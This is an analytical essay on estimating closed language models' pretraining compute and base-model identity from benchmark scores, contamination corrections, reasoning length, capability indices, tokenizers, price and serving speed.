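Outsiders seldom know a closed model's pretraining loss, but they can sometimes estimate its pretraining compute. The attainable scores that Zhang and colleagues calculated relate this compute directly to finished performance, for models that many different groups had post-trained in their own ways. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

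q = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute, and q is the attainable score. The curve starts at y₀ and rises by H in total, and a and b set its position and steepness.

Zhang and colleagues set the attainable score at the 98th percentile because the best score can be a fluke or a sign of cheating. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 48% on the hardest tier of MATH, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. Useful new methods usually spread to several models, so an isolated result like this more likely comes from leaked questions or training aimed narrowly at the benchmark.

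The table gives the attainable scores at 10²⁴ FLOP. The third column shows whether a curve fitted to models from one period still worked for models from the next.

| Benchmark | Attainable score | Stable over time? | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Less so at first | Large |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 70.0% | Yes | Small |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 56.3% | Yes | Small |
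| MATH, hardest tier | 53.9% | No | Large |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Yes | Small |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4% | Yes | Small |

To measure stability, Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods. If a curve from one period still holds in the next, about 2% of the newer models should score above it. On the four stable benchmarks, at most about 4% did.

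A curve can pass this test even if compute explains only a modest part of the differences between models. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curves missed their target by 2.2 points in the next period, but a flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6.

The last column matters when estimating a base model's raw score from its finished model's score. On MMLU-Pro, where post-training adds little, a strong finished model should score close to its base. In maths and instruction following, the finished score could be several times the raw one. On MuSR, unusually, larger models had no clear advantage over smaller ones until after post-training, so finished models' scores can show differences in potential that raw scores don't.

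Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest models in their data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest tier of MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro rise is compatible with the stable MMLU-Pro curve in the table because the table holds compute fixed, not model size. Developers have trained newer models of a given size on much more text, which may explain most of the rise on MMLU-Pro.

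An outsider can't correct an old maths curve by adding the same number of points everywhere, because when Zhang and colleagues evaluated another 2,400 open models, the curve for MATH had risen mainly at the high-compute end. Among frontier models with public leaderboard scores, they found that GPQA Diamond scores clearly rose with pretraining compute, but MATH and mock AIME scores did not. That comparison included far fewer models, so they could have missed a weak trend in maths. Even so, there is little basis for estimating a frontier model's pretraining compute from its maths scores.

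### From many benchmarks to one common factor

An earlier study, Ruan (2024), *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to fit a single law to about 100 public models from many developers instead of training new ones. One developer may get more out of the same compute than another, so a simple curve of scores against compute fits their models poorly. Ruan's law therefore assumes that a few underlying capabilities determine a model's scores on all benchmarks, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. Using this approach, Ruan could predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from its scores on simpler tests.

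That prediction goes from one set of scores to another, so it doesn't require knowing GPT-4's compute. Estimating compute from scores is harder. If one family of models needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain level of capability and another needs 3 × 10²³, a closed model at that level could have used either amount. An outsider can't tell which from the scores without also knowing how efficient the developer was.

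Zhang and colleagues later estimated the attainable limit instead of the average trend, and checked whether that limit stayed the same over time. They also combined benchmark scores into principal components, which are weighted combinations chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Three components captured about 95% of that variation. Only the first clearly rose with pretraining compute, and the attainable levels of the other two were almost flat.

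If closed models follow the same pattern, a model's overall level is better evidence about its pretraining than its particular strengths are. When a model follows instructions unusually well for its overall level, extra pretraining compute probably isn't the reason. But the overall level also partly reflects post-training, which raises many of the scores that go into it.

### When pretraining measures pick the wrong model

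The chess models differed in how much pretraining they had, whereas rival companies' models also differ in what kind. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested how well pretraining measures predict performance after fine-tuning when the kind of pretraining varies. They made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, training each on another 100 billion tokens and varying the mix of text, the filtering and the training objective. Some versions learned to predict the next token, some to fill in missing passages and some to do both. They then fine-tuned each version on three kinds of task.

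For each of the 1,225 pairs of versions, they checked whether a measure taken before fine-tuning correctly predicted which version did better afterwards. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Measure before fine-tuning | Common sense | Questions with retrieved text | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33 | 38 | 35 |
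| Perplexity on missing passages | 70 | 62 | 61 |
| Score with solved examples of retrieval questions | 70 | 77 | 70 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it ranks models in the same order as the loss. In about two pairs out of three, the version with the lower next-token loss did worse after fine-tuning. The mixture of objectives is a likely reason, since practice at filling in missing passages may have made some versions worse at ordinary prediction but better suited to fine-tuning. A classifier that the researchers trained to combine five measures was still wrong for about a quarter of pairs, though it did better when the gap in finished performance was large.

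These results and the chess results can both be true. Loss predicts finished performance well when models differ mainly in scale, as two successive models from one company might, but it can fail when models of the same size differ in their data or objectives. Earlier examples, such as the base that Han and colleagues trained with stronger weight decay, fit this explanation. Frontier developers may not vary their objectives as widely as Zeng and colleagues did, so next-token loss is probably no worse than a coin toss for comparing their models.

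A more specific measure can work across companies. Li and colleagues found their 0.91 correlation on complex instructions using base models from several developers, ranging from 4 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. They compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, so the relationship held despite differences in post-training. But a correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variation unexplained. The method also requires the probabilities the base model assigns to whole answers, which outsiders can't get for a closed model.

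The amount of pretraining can also affect the finished model's score very unevenly. Qi and colleagues took models of two sizes through the same later stages, ending with reinforcement learning. The models' percentage scores on maths problems were as follows.

| Tokens of general pretraining | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| 160 billion | 17.5 | 27.8 |
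| 320 billion | 20.1 | not reported |

Doubling the pretraining text from 80 to 160 billion tokens lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score by half a point and raised the 4-billion-parameter model's by 12 points. The smaller model trained on 320 billion tokens used about the same pretraining compute as the larger one trained on 80 billion, but scored 4.4 points higher. Shen and colleagues suggest that extra pretraining often stops helping because it barely lowers the loss. This could explain the smaller model's results, but not why the larger model scored lower than the smaller one at 80 billion tokens. Some of the unevenness may be chance, since each entry is based on a single model.

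### Working back from a score

Suppose an outsider sees a chess model that solves 24% of the medium-difficulty puzzles, and that every model gains 4 points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute. By Shen and colleagues' formula, a base model with a loss of 0.500 reaches that score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. A better base, with a loss of 0.475, reaches 32% after the same amount of RL (its R_ref). With only 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL, the better base scores 8 points lower, which is also 24%.

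These two bases reflect a large difference in pretraining compute. In the chess models, the loss approaches a floor of about 0.412 as compute grows. With the best choice of model size and number of tokens, the gap between the loss and that floor is roughly proportional to C^(−0.25), where C is now pretraining compute. The gap is 0.088 for the weaker base and 0.063 for the stronger one, so the stronger base needed about (0.088/0.063)⁴, or 3.8, times as much pretraining compute.

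Qi and colleagues' language models come close to the same situation. Their 1-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens scored 20.1% after reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, with about twice the pretraining compute, scored 22.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Anyone who saw only those scores would think the two bases were similar. The larger model scored 27.8% once it also had reinforcement learning.

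The chess example also shows how an outsider could attribute a gain from post-training to pretraining. Suppose a developer keeps the same base model, with a loss of 0.500, and raises the score from 16% to 24% by increasing RL compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. An outsider who assumes that RL compute stayed at 10¹⁸ would attribute the gain to a fall in loss from 0.500 to 0.475, and would wrongly conclude that the developer had used almost four times as much compute for pretraining.

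Knowing how much RL compute the developer used would help, but the outsider would also need to know how much that compute improved performance. If each tenfold increase actually added 3 points, the same mistake would lead the outsider to infer 2.7 times as much pretraining compute. At 5 points, they would infer more than 5 times as much.

Looking at more releases from the same company may not separate the effects of pretraining and RL. Shen and colleagues calculate that the best share of total compute to spend on RL rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. A developer who followed those calculations would increase pretraining and RL together, so you couldn't isolate the effect of either by comparing any two of its releases.

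Even with identical post-training, the inference becomes unreliable where the curve is flat. Suppose that finished scores on a benchmark follow

score = 90 × C / (C + 10²⁴),

where C is pretraining compute. Plotted against the logarithm of C, this is an S-shaped curve of the kind Zhang and colleagues fitted, with a maximum of 90%. The table shows the compute each score implies, and the range if the measured score could be wrong by 2 points.

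| Measured score | Implied compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Range with a 2-point error (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 6.5 to 10.3 |
| 88% | 44 | 21.5 to no upper limit |

In the middle of the curve, the 2-point error hardly matters. At 88% it makes an upper estimate of compute impossible, because the true score could be 90%, which the curve reaches only with infinite compute. Errors of this size are common, because one problem on a 30-problem test such as the AIME is worth 3.3 points.

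Improvements in post-training also cause larger errors in estimated pretraining compute near the top of the curve. If a better recipe raises a model's score from 45% to 50% without changing its base, the old curve implies 25% more pretraining compute. If it raises another model from 80% to 85%, the old curve implies more than twice as much. For a benchmark like MATH, where post-training has moved the whole curve, an outsider would have to refit it using recent models with known compute, a figure few frontier developers publish.

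Scores at the bottom of a curve are just as uninformative. In the chess formula, a score between 3.75% and 5.75% could come from a base model with a loss from 0.66 to 0.78, whereas near 43% the same 2-point range covers a difference in loss of only about 0.004. A harder benchmark can move a strong model off the flat top of the curve, but it puts older and smaller models on the flat bottom, where their scores help little in fitting the curve.

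## Whether benchmark comparisons can separate pretraining from everything else

Even on the steep part of a curve, a finished model's score also reflects training on similar tasks, the length of the model's reasoning, and how the test is set up. Researchers have proposed corrections for these influences, but outsiders don't have the access to closed models that most of the corrections require.

### Practice at the test's kind of task

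A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without showing it any of the questions. It might add multiple-choice exercises to the pretraining text, or choose between two sources of web pages by checking which leads to higher test scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons between models.

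They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Technical reports from about that time start to mention such practices. The pretraining text for Qwen 1.5 included instruction data, for example, and Google and Meta chose the text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores. To compare newer and older models at equal pretraining compute, the researchers fitted

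A = α × max(0, log C − c) + dN + r.

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from guessing. Models do no better than guessing until compute passes a threshold set by c, and above it accuracy rises at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so d is how much more accurate newer models are at the same compute. This difference was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

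The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Test | Models | Gap as released | Gap after the same practice |
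|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56 base models | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 56 base models | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 36 chat models | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K | 36 chat models | 15.4 | 2.7 |
| GPQA | Base models | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Base models | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest tier | Base models | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The chat models matter most to an outsider, and their gaps closed almost as fully as the base models' did. Much of the gap remained on MMLU-Pro and MATH, perhaps because the practice material didn't suit those tests. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, but most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant.

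Very heavy fine-tuning can hide real differences between base models, as the experiment with almost no pretraining showed, so it might have closed the gaps here too. But the practice material came to only 30 million tokens for MMLU and 200 million for GSM8K, and scores afterwards still rose steadily with pretraining compute. The researchers also created the gap on purpose by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies led the untouched ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and further practice for both groups removed the lead. The argument is weaker where it assumes that practice eventually stops helping, so that all the models end up equally prepared. Nobody can check this directly, because developers seldom publish their training data.

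These results suggest that, for a given amount of compute, pretraining had improved much less than the scores made it appear. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that correcting for practice reduces the apparent progress since November 2023 to about a sixth. The finding covers models up to mid-2024, and newer base models may still have been better overall, since many were trained with more compute.

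Developers can also target benchmarks during pretraining itself, which complicates the phrase "better pretraining". *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a classifier on those scores and uses it to filter the rest of the pretraining text. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the examples, so the method is far from copying the questions. A base model trained on the filtered text really is better at the benchmark, but it may not be better at tasks that weren't used to choose the text.

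### Asking the same question in another form

Part of the gap on MMLU came from the multiple-choice format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the models without showing them the options. They calculated the probability each model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. Newer models led by only 0.8 points with this method, compared with 6.8 when the options were listed. The newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and hadn't necessarily learned more about the subjects tested.

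The researchers also tried the reverse on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The usual scoring for both doesn't list the answer options, and under it newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers listed the options, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

An outsider usually can't get a closed model's probabilities for whole answers, but can leave out the multiple-choice options and ask the model to answer in its own words. This removes the advantage a model gets from practice at picking letters, but not the advantage it gets from practice at solving maths problems, because the format is a small part of what it learns from that practice.

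### Train-before-test

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same correction to 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then ranked the models on each benchmark by their new scores.

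If a ranking reflects something general about the models, it should be similar on different benchmarks. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that come in the same order on two benchmarks minus the share that come in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen pair of models came in the same order 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after.

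After fine-tuning, chat models often ranked close to their base models. In the paper's example ranking for question answering, the chat version of Gemma-2-9B was 17th as released and its base was 1st. After fine-tuning, they were 1st and 2nd. The base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-14B went from 2nd and 24th to 3rd and 4th. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, however, still finished nine places below its base. Even so, an outsider who could fine-tune a chat model would often get a fair idea of where its base ranked.

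Measuring how well the chat model predicts text is a poor substitute. Perplexity on text from 2025 predicted the ranking after fine-tuning well among base models, with an average τ of 0.78, but τ was only 0.51 among chat models. This is unsurprising, because post-training can make a model much worse at predicting text.

Train-before-test also depends on the practice material, and many reasoning benchmarks have no official training set. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Afterwards, its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose two stages of reinforcement learning instead. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then trains on the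 benchmark's questions without their answers, and is rewarded when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the single question moved the result by less than a point, and models did about equally well on a half of the test kept out of training.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and versions of it that others had post-trained for reasoning. In published results, the post-trained versions beat the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models went through the same reinforcement learning, almost none of that lead remained. Some of the original 27 points may come from differences in test set-up, because the scores came from several papers. The result still fits the elicitation view, since a short run of reinforcement learning without an answer key brought the base model level with most of the post-trained versions.

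Only the version that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by R1 kept a clear lead. It has the same base as the others, so if two closed models still differ after equal practice, the difference could come from distillation instead of the base.

### Fine-tuning a closed model

All of these corrections require further training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt acknowledge that some commercial providers don't make it easy to fine-tune their models, and they blame the providers. OpenAI will refuse new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from January 2027, which will make fine-tuning harder still.

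Where a company does sell fine-tuning, the results for chat models suggest that starting from a finished model is acceptable, but the outsider would need control over the training settings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their usual learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, made several models, including Llama 3 8B, worse at the benchmarks. They had to cut the rate to a tenth for those models. An outsider who couldn't lower it might blame the base model for low scores that the learning rate caused.

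Putting solved examples in the prompt is easier and works on any model, but it isn't an adequate replacement. The gaps of 7 and 19 points between newer and older models appeared even though every MMLU and GSM8K prompt contained five solved examples. So for most flagship models, outsiders can reduce the effect of practice by choosing unfamiliar tasks and formats, but they can't equalise practice across models.

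### How much of a reasoning model's gain comes from longer answers

Inference compute is easier to deal with, because outsiders can often see or limit how many tokens a model writes. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to separate the effect of longer answers from that of training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI models.)

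Researchers have expressed the gain from reasoning training as an equivalent amount of pretraining. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute, using models from one company. They then found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute used for the model without reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did as well as the curve predicts for a model with about nine times GPT-4o's compute.

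To split the gain between training and length, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Moving from 3.5 to 3.7 without thinking, and then turning thinking on, gave roughly equal gains when measured as multiples of compute. If the whole gain was equivalent to using ten times as much compute, for instance, each step was equivalent to using about 3.2 times as much, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10.

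Ho and Berg pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the supposed effect of training in this split came from longer answers. Thinking then multiplied 3.7's output by another 10 to 20.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used the same data in October 2025 to correct for this. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores plotted against the logarithm of answer length, then compared 3.5 Sonnet's score with the line's value at 3.5 Sonnet's answer length. The difference estimates how much training added without extra tokens, and the rest of the gain comes from longer answers. His results were as follows.

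| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest tier | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, making answers about 30 times as long raised the score by 28 points, or 19 points for each tenfold increase in length. At that rate, doubling the length adds about 6 points and tripling it adds 9. The version of 3.7 without thinking should therefore have gained at least 6 points from its longer answers, and it gained 6 from training. This accounts for much of the difference between Ord's result and the even split.

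The shares are still somewhat arbitrary. A model without reasoning training would probably have gained much less from answers 30 times as long, so the 28 points depend on training as well as length. Ord accepts this, and says that reinforcement learning allowed the model to use the extra tokens. He is mainly concerned with cost, since a developer pays for those tokens every time someone uses the model.

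In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch agrees that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but adds that this training lets models do tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference compute. Epoch doubts that longer outputs will remain a burden, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. It also questions Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Ord based that figure on the slopes in two OpenAI charts that have no numbers on the compute axis. Epoch considers this too little data to support the estimate, and notes that a better training algorithm can more than double the slope.

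According to Epoch, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. A better base model could explain the drop, but so could training that rewards shorter reasoning. Comparing models at the same price doesn't separate these causes either. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly through competition and better hardware, so the same money buys different amounts of computation at different dates.

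For measuring pretraining, the larger weakness of both estimates is that they start from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a chat model, not a base model. If Anthropic also improved the pretraining between the two releases, the 6 points that Ord credits to reinforcement learning include that improvement. His conclusion about longer answers would still hold, because reinforcement learning would then have contributed even less. But an outsider could not tell how much of the 6-point gain came from each stage.

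Open models don't always provide a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek nominally made R1 from DeepSeek-V3, but Ho and Berg note that it had already trained V3 partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1.

### What thinking-off scores measure

Many companies let users switch thinking off, but this doesn't undo any training, so the resulting scores aren't the base model's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same weights with and without extended thinking, so the changes from SFT and reinforcement learning remain. With thinking off, the model can also reason in its visible answer, which is one reason those answers were longer than 3.5 Sonnet's.

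Comparing two models with thinking off is still useful because it removes most of the difference in inference compute, and limiting the length of visible answers can remove more. A stricter version asks for the answer alone, without workings, so the model has to reason within a single forward pass (one run through the network to produce a token). Epoch AI says that this ability appears to be growing exponentially, that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause, and that it may require larger models. If so, scores without workings may reflect pretraining more closely than ordinary thinking-off scores do. The evidence is still slight, and a developer could train a model to answer without workings too.

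### Leaked questions, faulty questions and ceilings

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training, which researchers call contamination. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that outsiders can't measure it directly without the training data. They examined 30 models and found that the public could assess the overlap between training data and benchmark questions for only nine. Four of those had open training data, and for the other five the developers had published overlap statistics and described their methods.

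Writing new questions after a model's release avoids contamination, but the model may still have practised the task. Access to GPQA's questions is restricted, and MuSR was new when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it. Newer models still led older ones by about 1.5 points on both benchmarks, but the lead disappeared once all the models had practised the task.

Faulty questions cause another problem. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of questions, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a model that scores higher has probably guessed or memorised some of the wrong answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a correction for ceilings and guessing that works here too:

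corrected score = max(0, (p − g) / (m − g)),

where p is the raw score, g the score from guessing and m the highest score a model can get. On a four-option test with a ceiling of 95%, raw scores of 60% and 74% become 50% and 70%. The models are 20 points apart rather than 14. The correction is only as good as the estimate of the ceiling, and it can't recover differences between models that have both reached it.

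Scores on a saturated benchmark lie near the ceiling, where they barely rise as models improve. Comparing several generations of models therefore takes both easy and hard tests, which creates the problem of putting their scores on one scale.

### The program around the model

A score also depends on the program that runs the test. Sampling settings and prompts can matter a lot, even for a single answer. One Qwen2.5-7B base model's MATH500 scores varied by almost 30 points depending on them.

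The effect can be larger in agent tasks, where the model uses tools over many steps. The agent software controls which tools the model can use, how much of its earlier work stays in the prompt and whether it may try again after an error. If a model writes a correct program 40% of the time, and the software runs the tests and allows one fresh attempt after a failure, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.6², or 64%, with the same weights. Allowing two fresh attempts instead of one raises it to 78%. A company that launches a new model along with better software may therefore report a gain that the old model could also have made with that software.

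Running every model in the same software can still favor some models, because developers train models to work with particular tools. WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning tasks, gives every model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures of progress and found one in three of them, but not in WeirdML, where progress looked steady. Epoch suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such tight limits, though WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

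### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The ECI is designed to compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the difficulty of each question. Epoch AI gives the formula for a maths index that it built in this way and put on the same scale as the ECI. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

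P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The third quantity, aⱼ, is how sharply the question distinguishes between models. With a = 1, a model one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one four units above it succeeds 98% of the time. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known results. Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The ECI applies the same kind of model to scores on whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

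This makes scores from easy and hard tests comparable. If a few models have been tested on both, their results show how much more difficult the harder one is, and every other model can then be placed on the same scale. Saturated benchmarks do little harm, because an extra unit of ability hardly changes the predicted score on them.

The formula gives each model a single ability and has no term for where that ability came from. Imagine two benchmarks of equal difficulty, one on knowledge and one on maths, each with a = 1 and b = 0. One model scores 50% on knowledge and 80% on maths, and another scores the reverse. Both get an ability of 0.62, because σ(0.62) is 65%, the average of their two scores. They get the same index score even though the first could be a small base model with a lot of reinforcement learning and the second a large base model with little.

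How well one number describes a model also depends on how the model was prepared for the benchmarks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fitted the same type of formula to 102 language models without post-training, and got worse results with one ability for all benchmarks than with a separate ability for each. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that a single factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores among models as released, and 86% after fine-tuning on each benchmark. That factor also rose with pretraining compute. A combined score would therefore be better evidence about pretraining if every model were first given the same fine-tuning, but the ECI uses models as released.

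The timing of changes in the index doesn't reveal their cause either. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch later fitted separate trends to models with and without reasoning, but warned that the division isn't clean. Within the same few months, developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning in post-training and began to release models that produce reasoning tokens. Three of Epoch's four measures, including the ECI, also concentrate on maths and programming, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

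### A comparison an outsider could defend

Two successive models from one company are the best to compare, because they probably differ less in their training data than rival companies' models do. Both should answer the same new questions, in their own words, through the same software. The tester should run each model with several limits on answer length and report how many tokens it used. A single low limit would be unfair to a model trained to reason at length, because it may run out of tokens before reaching an answer. If the models' tokenizers differ, counting characters is a better way to match lengths.

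A comparison should report knowledge and reasoning results separately. Questions about rare facts belong with the knowledge results, for the same reasons that IKP scores are fairly stable over time. Tests on which reasoning brings little improvement are also worth including. Ho and Berg found that about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and that reasoning models had little advantage on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. A gain on such a test is less likely to come from longer answers, though it doesn't necessarily reflect better pretraining.

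The figures below are invented to show how an outsider might read the results.

| Test | Old model | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts, no refusals allowed | 40% | 41% | 52% |
| Maths, answer only | 12% | 13% | 21% |
| Maths, 2,000 tokens | 50% | 58% | 59% |
| Maths, 30,000 tokens | 62% | 85% | 84% |

An ordinary maths leaderboard would report only the last row, where A and B look like equal improvements. But A recalls no more facts than the old model and is hardly better without workings, so its gains more likely come from more reinforcement learning on a similar base. B improved on every row, including those that longer answers can't affect, so it probably has a larger or better base.

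The case that B has a new base is stronger than the case that A does not. A's 8-point lead over the old model at 2,000 tokens could come from reinforcement learning or from mathematical text added late in pretraining, which could have made its base better at maths without teaching it more rare facts.

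## Whether outsiders can tell that two models share a base model

Test scores can suggest that a new release has the same base as the old one, as they did for model A in the invented example, but they can't prove it. A gain between two releases is evidence about pretraining only if the base changed.

A developer can train a new base from random weights or post-train the same pretrained weights a second time. As a middle course, it can continue pretraining the old base on new text, perhaps for trillions of tokens, and then post-train the result. People call the further-pretrained base new or old as it suits them, and much of the argument about OpenAI's recent models comes from this ambiguity.

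### Announcements, cut-off dates and tokenizers

A plain statement from the developer is the best evidence an outsider can get. According to Li, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.1 as a post-training update, which means it has the same base as Opus 4. Most launch announcements are much vaguer, and version numbers don't help because each company numbers its models differently.

Developers usually publish a knowledge cut-off, the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. An outsider can check it by asking about events month by month and seeing where the answers become unreliable. OpenAI lists a cut-off of September 30, 2024 for GPT-5.1, August 31, 2025 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and December 1, 2025 for GPT-5.5. A later date shows that the developer trained on newer text, but not that it trained a new base from scratch, because continued pretraining also moves the date.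 An unchanged date doesn't show that two models share a base, since a company can train two bases from scratch on the same text.

The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, is another clue. Developers choose it before pretraining, and the network learns a separate set of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. An outsider can detect a change by sending the same passages to two models and comparing the number of tokens billed. A new tokenizer makes a new base more likely, although a developer can also give an existing model a new tokenizer and retrain it to adapt. An unchanged tokenizer is very weak evidence of a shared base, since the Qwen2.5 models of different sizes use the same tokenizer but each has its own base.

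### Price and speed

To write a token, a server has to read from memory every parameter the model uses for that token, so the model's speed limits how many parameters it can use per token. Suppose a server reads 20 trillion bytes a second and a model writes 100 tokens a second for one user. The server can then read at most 200 billion bytes per token. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model uses at most 200 billion parameters per token.

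That limit depends heavily on details that companies don't disclose. If the developer has compressed the weights to half a byte each, the limit rises to 400 billion parameters. If the developer also has a small model draft several tokens ahead for the large one to check together, and each pass through the large model yields two tokens on average, the limit doubles again to 800 billion. The calculation also leaves out the parameters that a mixture-of-experts model doesn't use for a given token.

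Epoch AI estimated the sizes of closed models from their speed and price in 2024. Li notes that Epoch acknowledged an uncertainty of more than a factor of two, because outsiders don't know the hardware, how many users share it at once, or how far the developer has compressed the weights. If two such estimates are each uncertain by a factor of two, with independent errors, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, so comparing them would not reveal a new base model 50% larger than the old one.

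Prices are even cruder evidence, though a very large difference probably means something. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, treats this difference as a probable sign of the model's size. But GPT-4.5's price was 15 times as high for input and 10 times as high for output, and neither number is a ratio of parameters, because a price also includes whatever margin the company thinks it can get.

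GPT-5.5 is an example of how little an outsider can infer from smaller differences between models. It costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4, and runs at the same speed. An outsider could take the higher price as a sign that the model is larger, or the equal speed as a sign that it is the same size. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that larger models are often slower to serve, and that the speed stayed the same because it redesigned its serving system. One improvement in how the system divides up work made token generation more than 20% faster. Equal speed on a different serving system is therefore not evidence of equal size.

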